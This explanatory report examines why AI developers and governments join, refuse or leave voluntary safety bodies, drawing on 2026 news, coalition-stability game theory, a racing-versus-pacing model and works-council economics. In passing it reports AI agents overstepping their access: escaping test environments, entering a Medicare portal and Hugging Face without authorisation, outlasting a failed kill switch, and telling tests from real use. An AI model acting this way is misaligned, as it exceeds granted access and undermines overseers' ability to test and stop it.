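# Why AI Developers and Governments Join, Refuse or Leave Voluntary Joint Safety Bodies

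## What a joint safety body is and why joining is voluntary

A joint safety body is a standing committee, forum or association in which at least two of three parties (developers, government and workers) take part in safety decisions or share safety information. Developers are the companies that build the hazardous technology. In older industries, the equivalent party is power plant operators, airlines or factory owners. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which groups of companies did much to improve safety through voluntary programmes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have begun to form similar groups, and the paper draws lessons for them from both industries.

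The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most of what AI companies do to manage the risks of more capable models remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. It counts twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing those risks.

This report also discusses associations made up only of developers, although they do not strictly meet the definition of a joint safety body. Such an association is a self-regulatory organisation if it sets and enforces rules for its members, meaning a body that an industry runs or funds to police itself, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. A company deciding whether to join one faces much the same choice as with a joint safety body, and the government's role in a body can change while it is still being planned. The Information's *Google,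 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described, from unnamed sources, a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

### The jobs such a body can do

A safety body can do any of five jobs, which require very different things of members. Knowing only that a company "joined a safety body" therefore means knowing very little about what membership involves.

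Advisory arrangements are the least demanding because nobody has to act on the advice. For example, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, a group of senior officials, agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology.

Standard setting means deciding what counts as safe practice, including how to test a model before release, which incidents to report, and who is qualified to audit. The planned Authority would write guidelines for incident reports and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. A member's own practices may not meet the standard, which is one good reason to want to help draft it.

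In information sharing, members tell one another about attacks, failures and near misses. In 2014, the American competition authorities described a limited form for cybersecurity, in which companies would exchange technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not information about prices, customers or strategic plans.

Inspection means having an outsider examine a developer's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, already does some of this. Asianet Newsable reports that the people planning the Authority disagree over whether it should test models as well, and that some think CAISI lacks the resources to do it thoroughly.

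A joint body may also sanction members by fining, suspending or expelling them. The planners modelled the Authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, but Stan notes that they have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The comparison also makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker expelled from it loses that business, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep training models.

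### What each party brings, and what it risks

Developers bring their models to a joint safety body, along with records of what has gone wrong with them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had broken out of test environments. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had overstepped acceptable bounds.

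A developer that shares this material risks helping its rivals and may also face antitrust problems, because the law forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former officials, who mostly doubt that safety work needs a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His view is more reassuring for a company that wants to share a threat signature than for one considering an agreement on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover.

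Government brings legal authority and classified knowledge, as the White House task force illustrates. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force and that its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Officials risk lending their authority to rules that protect the companies already in the lead. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that start-ups cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments as large laboratories can. Officials who approve a model also share the blame if it later does harm.

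Workers know how their workplace runs, including which checks people skip when a deadline is close. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest in-house models have become unsafe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Managers might well not bring those concerns to a committee. But a worker who speaks up can lose a job or a career, and a workers' representative who votes for a decision finds it harder to denounce it afterwards. Bodies that seat governments, employers and workers are called tripartite, and none of the current AI bodies is tripartite. Even the list of groups that the task force is to consult (consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and industry leaders) does not name unions.

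### Why membership rests on consent

No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to join a joint safety body, and in early October 2026 there was little prospect of one. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that President Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation. Existing laws tend to regulate developers' conduct without requiring membership. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties whether or not it belongs to a joint body. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that an American order requiring reports above 10^26 operations is no longer in force.

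A government that preferred to compel companies would still depend on them for information. On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Outsiders are unlikely to detect a failure like that unless the company tells them.

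Outside testing can replace only part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. That readiness depends on the company running the model cooperating and the user having no more than moderate capabilities. The ratings are one author's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the dependence on cooperation is hard to dispute because a company that keeps the logs can also alter them. A law can order a company to hand over records, but officials have to know what to ask for, while a willing member may volunteer information they hadn't thought to request.

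National borders are the remaining obstacle. The Medicare case involved an American company's agent and an Australian government system, and neither country's legislature can write rules for both. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, declaring that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Governments also join international bodies by consent, because no world legislature can make them.

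### The AI bodies that exist or are planned

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest of the industry groups covered here, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of a newer plan for an AI safety organization. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord is short and has no committee of its own, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

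The evidence for the Standards Authority is weaker. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The body's name and planned tasks come from The Information's unnamed sources.

| Body | Members | Job | Legal force | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
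| Frontier Model Forum | Developers; founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Safety standards and information sharing | None | 李; Simpson and colleagues |
| Government testing institutes, such as CAISI | Government staff; developers supply models | Testing models, including before release | Voluntary for developers in the US | Asianet Newsable; Crowell & Moring |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with the president | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight, meetings on standards | None; "morally binding", in Trump's words | Infosecurity Magazine |
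| White House task force | Senior officials | Federal coordination; a report within 120 days | No announced power to enforce the Accord as of 5 October 2026 | Crowell & Moring; El Cronista |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; membership rules undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | None; enforcement powers undecided | Stan; 李 |

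Together, the Accord and the task force come closest to a joint body, because company representatives and officials meet to discuss how to carry out the Accord. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped found the Forum, signed the Accord and are planning the Authority. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not among the companies reported to be planning the Authority.

### The participation condition

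A party joins a voluntary body only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. This is the participation condition, and what the party gets by staying out or leaving is its outside option.

Suppose three colleagues who live on the same side of town think about driving to work together. One owns a car and the other two take a slow bus. Sharing would save the owner some petrol money, but she would have to make a detour and leave at a fixed time. If that inconvenience matters more to her than the money, she will drive alone, even if she likes her colleagues and the idea of sharing, and there will be no car pool, however much the others want one. They can offer to pay more of the petrol, or walk to her street, until sharing leaves her no worse off than driving alone. They will accept a good deal of inconvenience themselves, because their alternative is the bus. The owner is the stronger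 party because she has the best outside option and the group loses the most if she stays out.

A developer that can release its models without anyone's approval is in something like her position, and a government that could legislate instead of negotiating sometimes is too. "Doing well" has a broad meaning here, since a company may care about its reputation or about safety for its own sake, and a government may care about votes or a national lead. The comparison also depends on expectations, which an accident or a draft law can change overnight.

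Joining a safety body is different from complying with its rules. The six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, but the White House did not announce dates for much of the work until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. For two months, a company could therefore be a signatory in good standing without having hired an auditor. Signing required little, and each later step adds its own burden, so a company can reconsider at each one whether taking part is worthwhile.

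A developer that hasn't joined a body can still follow its standard because a customer or the law requires it. Amodei, a signatory, wrote on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as Ya Libnan reports. His company would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals, which is part of what Sacks objects to, but he is still right that voluntary promises can't ensure that every developer complies.

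### How participation fails

Participation can fail in three ways. The simplest is that the body never forms. The federally supervised version of the Standards Authority stalled inside the Trump administration. Its industry-only successor was meant to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026, but the target period had not yet ended.

A body can also form without a party it needs. The governments of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The companies that signed promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, and those promises may be useful even without the missing parties. How much the absences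 matter depends on what the body does. It can give sound advice with half the industry missing, but a shared limit on dangerous releases does little to restrain a developer that never accepted it.

Finally, members can stay in name but stop contributing, which is the hardest failure to see because the membership list does not change. The company still sends someone to the meetings, perhaps someone more junior each year, while its incident reports become less detailed and its auditors get less access. The AI bodies are too young to offer a clear case. 李 relays a remark from one unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which need not solve the problem. This is only one person's view, but the worry is reasonable. If members wanted a safety body only so that they could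 point to it, they have little reason to put work into it once it opens.

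## When a developer gains by joining, and when it gains by staying out

When one developer makes its models safer, its rivals benefit too. They face fewer frightened customers and less pressure for new laws, and they avoid any catastrophe the work prevents. But the developer that did the work pays for all of it. A company that enjoys safety or a good reputation at others' expense is a free rider, and a voluntary body has to give each company some reason not to free ride.

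*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a commercial version of the problem, in which one provider rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad advice. Through the fees it negotiates, the provider recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The paper leaves out catastrophic risk, where the shortfall is probably larger because most of the people harmed would not be customers of the provider or the firms.

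### Two tests of stability

Let M(k) stand for what each member gets when a body has k members, and O(k) for what each outsider gets. A company that would be the kth member meets the participation condition if

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1).

The right-hand side uses k − 1 because the body would have one fewer member without this company. Comparing today's members with today's outsiders, M(k) against O(k), leaves out the effect of the company's own departure on everyone else.

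The tests that economists build on this comparison go back to *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studied price-fixing cartels. Members of a cartel hold back output to raise the price. Outsiders sell as much as they like at the raised price, so in this model they always earn more than members do. The economist George Stigler had remarked in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But a member that leaves also brings the price down, and may end up worse off. A cartel is therefore stable if it passes two tests. It is internally stable if no member gains by leaving (O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)), and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining (M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)).

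With a finite number of identical firms, a stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with one firm and adds others one at a time for as long as the next firm would gain by joining. This process must end, and the cartel it ends with is stable. That cartel may be small. In one example that d'Aspremont and colleagues give, the only stable cartel has three members, however many more firms the industry has. If firms are so numerous that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, which favours a stable cartel.

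In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) applied the stability test to pollution treaties and added a profitability test, which requires that countries do better with the treaty than with none. They found that stable coalitions existed but tended to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. A treaty can easily pass the profitability test and fail the stability test. In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) attributed this to the incentive to free ride.

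### Six firms and a costly safety measure

Suppose six equal developers can each adopt a safety measure, such as a programme to find how AI agents break out of test environments. Adopting the measure costs a firm 10 and gives every firm, including the adopter, a benefit of 4. A firm that adopted it alone would lose 6, so no firm does.

Members of a joint body do whatever benefits them most as a group. With two members, each measure would bring the pair a total of 8, less than its cost of 10, so neither member adopts it. With three members, each measure brings the group 12, so all three adopt it. In a body of k members, where k is at least three, each member nets 4k − 10 and each outsider gets 4k.

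| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All six firms together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 84 |

A coalition of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth firm would raise its benefit from 12 to 16 by joining, but it would have to contribute 10, leaving it with 6 instead of the 12 it gets by staying out. Larger coalitions are unstable because members gain by leaving. In a body of six, for example, a member could leave and get 20 instead of 14.

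The body of three achieves half of what is possible. Even that is not guaranteed, because having no agreement is also stable in a weak sense. Finus (2008) points out in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that a single country changes nothing by announcing it will join a treaty nobody else has joined. Here three firms would have to join at the same time, so founders have good reason to announce together.

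The example also assumes that members do what they agreed to. Finus separates the incentive to stay out from the incentive to join and then cheat, and notes that models of membership usually deal only with the first. A member of the body of three that secretly skipped its measure would get 8 instead of 2. That is a strong temptation, so a body of this kind needs a way to check on its members.

### A clause that requires everyone

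Now suppose the founders add a minimum-participation clause to the charter, so that nobody has to do anything until all six firms have joined. A firm that stays out now gets 0 instead of 20, because its refusal stops the whole programme. It would get 14 by joining, so it joins.

A clause requiring four members would also keep a body of four together, since each member nets 6 and would lose it by leaving. But the two firms outside would get 16 each, so every firm would rather be one of them, and they might all wait for someone else to sign. Requiring all six to join removes the advantage of staying out, but it lets any one firm block the whole body.

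If one of the six gained only 1 from each measure instead of 4, the full programme would leave it 4 worse off, and it would refuse. The other five could persuade it to join by paying it 1 each, which would leave them with 13 each and the reluctant firm with 1. Carraro found that such payments, financed by the members themselves, could enlarge a coalition and even bring in every country, but only with some form of commitment. A firm with a good alternative to joining may also hold out for much more than 1.

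### Whether the threat to abandon the body is believable

The clause works only if five firms would actually do nothing when a sixth refused. But they would get nothing by respecting the clause and 10 each by dropping it and going ahead. The sixth firm knows this, so it may refuse, wait for the others to drop the clause, and collect 20. The body of three needs no such threat, because the two remaining firms would stop in their own interest.

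*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of treaties that no third party can enforce, one of which includes this problem. In that model, countries deal with one another repeatedly, and a threat counts only if they would not prefer to renegotiate when the time came to carry it out. Treaties achieve little in both models.

Other theorists are more hopeful. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the pessimists' thesis, that only small groups of countries will ever sign together, with an optimistic thesis that a coalition of all of them can be stable. Much of the disagreement depends on what the other members do after one leaves. In one optimistic version that Finus describes, the remaining countries all go back to acting alone. Under that assumption, full membership is stable for the six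 firms, because a firm that leaves gets 0. It is not stable if the remaining five keep cooperating. A minimum-participation clause is meant to make the optimists' assumption true by contract.

Firms might also look further ahead than the two tests allow. Finus mentions a stricter idea, farsighted stability, in which a party considers the whole chain of reactions to its move. A firm that left the body of six might expect a second to follow, and then a third, until only three members remained. It would end up with 12, less than the 14 it gave up, so it would stay, even without a clause. How much weight this deserves is hard to know, since the firm has to be confident that two others would leave.

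For AI developers, a threat to suspend cooperation until everyone joins is most believable where the work is worth little with a member missing. Five companies that share incident reports would probably go on sharing them without a sixth, so a threat to stop would be hard to believe. But a common limit on dangerous releases does little good if a leading company stays outside it, so the others might well not follow it even without a clause suspending it until everyone has accepted.

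### Benefits that only members get

Another way to bring in the fourth firm is to offer members a benefit that outsiders can't have. Economists call this a club good, after James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash later applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, where members share the reputation attached to the programme's name. In the six-firm example, the fourth firm pays 10 for a measure that brings it 4, so a members-only benefit worth more than 6 would make joining worthwhile. The same is true for the fifth and sixth firms.

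A body of AI developers could offer its members early warning of attacks on other members, or a certificate that insurers and large customers recognise. But withholding a warning about a dangerous flaw from non-members would itself be unsafe, and the certificate would stop giving its holders an advantage once every developer had one. If companies can get the certificate without adopting the required safety measures, they will be tempted to join and skip the measures.

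*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes payments between members and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for enlarging a coalition. Issue linkage means tying the agreement to another, ideally one that can exclude outsiders. For example, developers might tie a safety agreement to a joint research programme open only to signatories.

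Control over admission can also help a coalition hold together. Finus reports simulations of a climate treaty among twelve world regions. When any region could join freely, no coalition was stable. When existing members voted on newcomers, one coalition was stable under majority voting and three under unanimity. The vote kept out regions that would have gained by joining but would have made existing members worse off, causing them to leave. Allowing several treaties side by side did better still. The best of those outcomes captured only about 12 per cent of the possible gain from full cooperation, and the best of six schemes for payments between members captured about 36 per cent. Finus warns that such models support only qualitative conclusions. An AI body that picked its members would also invite Ferguson's complaint about moat-digging.

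### Wide membership or demanding duties

A body can also attract members by requiring less of them. Almost every country signed the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, which, as Finus notes, contained no specific duty to cut emissions. Five years later, only 38 states accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaty promises largely because treaties seldom require much beyond what states would have done anyway. A perfect record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a body achieves anything.

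Changing one number in the six-firm example has a similar effect. Suppose the founders replace the measure with a paperwork requirement that still costs 10 but gives every firm a benefit of only 1.8. Five members would together get 9 from each set of paperwork, less than it costs, so members act only when all six firms have joined. Full membership is now stable without any clause, because a single departure ends the programme. But the whole industry gains just 4.8, compared with 42 from the body of three in the original example. Full membership doesn't show that the body achieves much, because it came easily when firms had so little to gain from staying out.

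The White House Accord asked its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Six companies signed the accord. That wording does not specify how much the auditor may see or publish. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. A broad agreement that requires little may still be worth having if its members add to it later.

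### *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*

In the six-firm example, every measure adds some safety, so three careful firms are better than none. The danger is different if one company can bring disaster on everyone by pushing too far ahead, however careful the others are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written that September after Amodei had called for companies to slow the development of the most capable models. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement.

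Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Development carries no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk at once, because the model that is too capable still exists.

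In a simple model where development costs nothing, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance at the same pace.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses a point at which to stop and wait. Firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause. If they are too far above it, waiting isn't worthwhile, so they race.

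Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the model's actual risk. The outcome depends on the size of this number. In an equilibrium here, each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race, and neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone.

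| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium; two level firms never pace for good |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing regardless is not |

The cutoffs are easier to follow when the risk above the threshold is constant. The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of α − β for every unit of capability forgone. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up α per unit, because it also falls behind. In the middle region, the danger justifies slowing down only if the other firm does too.

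In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of initial profit, two firms that are level get 0.40 each if both pace and about 0.34 each if both race. If one firm starts slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That 1.5 per cent difference is enough to make the leader race, even though level firms are about 14 per cent worse off when both race than when both pace.

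Firms can therefore slow down without a government if the danger is high enough, though in the middle region each must also expect the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain this with a simple threat that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. This threat is more believable than the one in the six-firm charter because a firm in the middle region does best to race once its rival is racing. A joint safety body could be most useful in this region, since the firms already want the same outcome and mainly need assurance that the other will pace. Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But where risk rises steadily with distance from the threshold, firms may still race even if safety research is nearly as fast as development.

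So far each firm can see how capable the other is. In another version of the model, a rival learns about a firm's progress only when the firm deploys its model, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low and survives any lag if it is high. At hazards in between, pacing survives only if the lag is below a certain limit. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, that limit is about 0.6 units of time, enough for a secret lead of 0.3 units of capability. These units of time don't correspond to calendar time, so the result can't be used to work out how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag.

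The model leaves out much that matters to a real safety body. It has only two firms, so no third firm can catch up while both wait. The firms can't speed up safety research by paying for more of it. They care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about harm to society. The most doubtful assumption is probably that both firms know the risk of disaster and agree on it. If one firm thinks disaster very unlikely and the other doesn't, the first may race when the second would gladly have slowed down with it.

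### Two choices Anthropic made in 2026

On 12 September Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company that day. The offer carried risks for Anthropic whether or not anyone matched it, since outsiders might publish bad news or take secrets to a rival. But it did not require the company to slow down, and some of the benefit, such as a better reputation with customers and officials, would go to Anthropic alone. OpenAI also had reason to follow, because refusing would have looked bad after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

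The drawbacks became clearer once the companies had to agree on terms. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and the two companies already ran a joint business group, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators had objected to in an open letter.

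Anthropic's later arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is stricter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that since 15 October six METR employees have had desks at the company and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged exchanges or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can black out passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

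OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge, because assessors get only the access each evaluation needs. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge, which may mean that it now intends to keep only the Accord, the weaker of the two promises.

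Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

These arrangements probably cannot yet do what Fudenberg and Koh hope for. Pacing depends on a rival learning how fast a company is advancing. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, which is valuable but does not measure how fast OpenAI is advancing. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and a competitor would want to see those details before slowing down. An evaluator could perhaps confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace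 without revealing those details, but the companies would first need to agree on a pace.

In February, Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

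The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A company loses fairly little by letting evaluators in when its rivals don't. If it pauses and its rivals don't, it can lose its competitive position, and a competitor that knows the company will pause regardless has less reason to slow down. The old pledge's one advantage was that outsiders could hold Anthropic to it without first settling who was ahead.

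The new condition partly resembles the pacing strategy, in which a leader waits for its rival. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level also hold back together. The policy, as Semafor described it, does not require a company without a clear lead to pause. If every developer adopted this rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause.

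## Why the stronger party offers less than the body needs

The six firms in the earlier example were equals, and each only had to decide whether to join. Most joint safety bodies bring together parties of unequal strength, and the stronger one also influences how much power the body has. A developer might welcome a committee that gives advice but refuse one that can delay a release.

*An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995) explains why an employer would limit a works council's power even when a stronger council would produce more for the employer and workers together. A works council is a committee that employees elect to deal with management. Most Western European countries require councils in workplaces above a certain size and give them rights to information and consultation. In Germany, some decisions also need the council's agreement. Most of the managers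 Freeman and a colleague interviewed thought their councils were valuable, so it is odd that the law has to require them.

### Power enlarges the gain and changes who gets it

Let x stand for the council's power and R(x) for the joint gain, the total that the firm and its workers divide. A little power raises R because workers know things managers don't, and they speak more freely when they have some control over how managers use the information. Too much power lowers R because decisions slow down and management loses control of them.

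The workers' share of the gain, τ(x), keeps rising with x, since a council that can hold up a decision can ask for something in return. The firm keeps [1 − τ(x)]R(x), which is largest where

R′(x) = τ′(x)R(x) / [1 − τ(x)].

Here R′ and τ′ are the rates at which the joint gain and the workers' share rise with power. Everything on the right is positive, so the joint gain is still rising at the point where the firm would stop adding power.

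For example, with invented numbers, suppose x runs from 0 to 1, the joint gain is 100 + 80x − 40x², and the weaker side's share is 0.2 + 0.4x.

| Power x | Joint gain | Weaker side's share | Weaker side gets | Stronger side gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no body) | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 114.4 | 28% | 32.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.42 | 126.5 | 37% | 46.6 | 80.0 |
| 0.70 | 136.4 | 48% | 65.5 | 70.9 |
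| 1 | 140 | 60% | 84 | 56 |

Raising the body's power, x, from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.8 to the joint gain, of which the stronger side keeps about 0.64. The same step moves 0.4 per cent of the existing joint gain of 100 to the weaker side, so the stronger side loses 0.40 but still comes out ahead. At x = 0.20, the stronger side would gain about 0.46 from another step of the same size and lose about 0.46, so it stops there. The joint gain is then about 114. Giving the body full power (x = 1) would raise the joint gain to 140 but leave the stronger side with 56 instead of 82.

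The weaker side wouldn't reliably choose the best level of power either. If the scale extended to x = 1.5, the joint gain would fall to 130, but the weaker side would take 80 per cent of it and get 104 instead of 84. Freeman and Lazear conclude that workers would choose too much power for the same reason that firms choose too little.

The firm, as the stronger side, may also prefer no council at all. The best council for the firm is worth only 2.4 more to it than having none, and elections, meetings and time away from work all cost something. If those costs reduce the joint gain by 5, the firm can get at most about 79 from any council, so it chooses to have none and keeps its 80. A council with full power would still have produced 135 for the two sides together.

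Freeman and Lazear find a similar shortfall in what firms disclose. Suppose a firm in trouble will close unless its workers speed up. The workers can't see the accounts, and they distrust claims of hardship because a prosperous firm could also profit from making them. Opening the books in bad times would persuade the workers, but they would then infer from closed books that times were good and refuse to speed up. The firm therefore opens its books only if it expects to gain more in bad times than it loses in good ones. It ignores what the workers would gain from knowing, so it discloses less often than would be best for both sides together.

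This argument depends on the weaker side's share rising with the body's power. If that share stayed at 20 per cent however powerful the body was, the stronger side would also want x = 1.

### Side payments and binding promises

The extra 26 or so available at full power (x = 1) is enough to make both sides better off than at x = 0.20. If the weaker side paid the stronger side 35 at x = 1, the stronger side would have 91 and the weaker side 49. According to the Coase theorem, parties that can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will find such a deal. Freeman and Lazear acknowledge that their result contradicts the theorem. This is because the two sides in their model have only one tool, the council's power, for both enlarging the gain and dividing it.

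Real parties have more options, but it is still hard for the weaker party to pay the stronger one to accept a stronger body. Workers seldom have the money to pay an employer for a stronger council before it has produced anything. If they accept lower wages in advance, the employer can keep the saving and ignore the council later. If they promise to pay afterwards, they will have the power to refuse by then. For a safety body, a government might have to pay, and voters may not see why they should pay a rich company to accept inspection.

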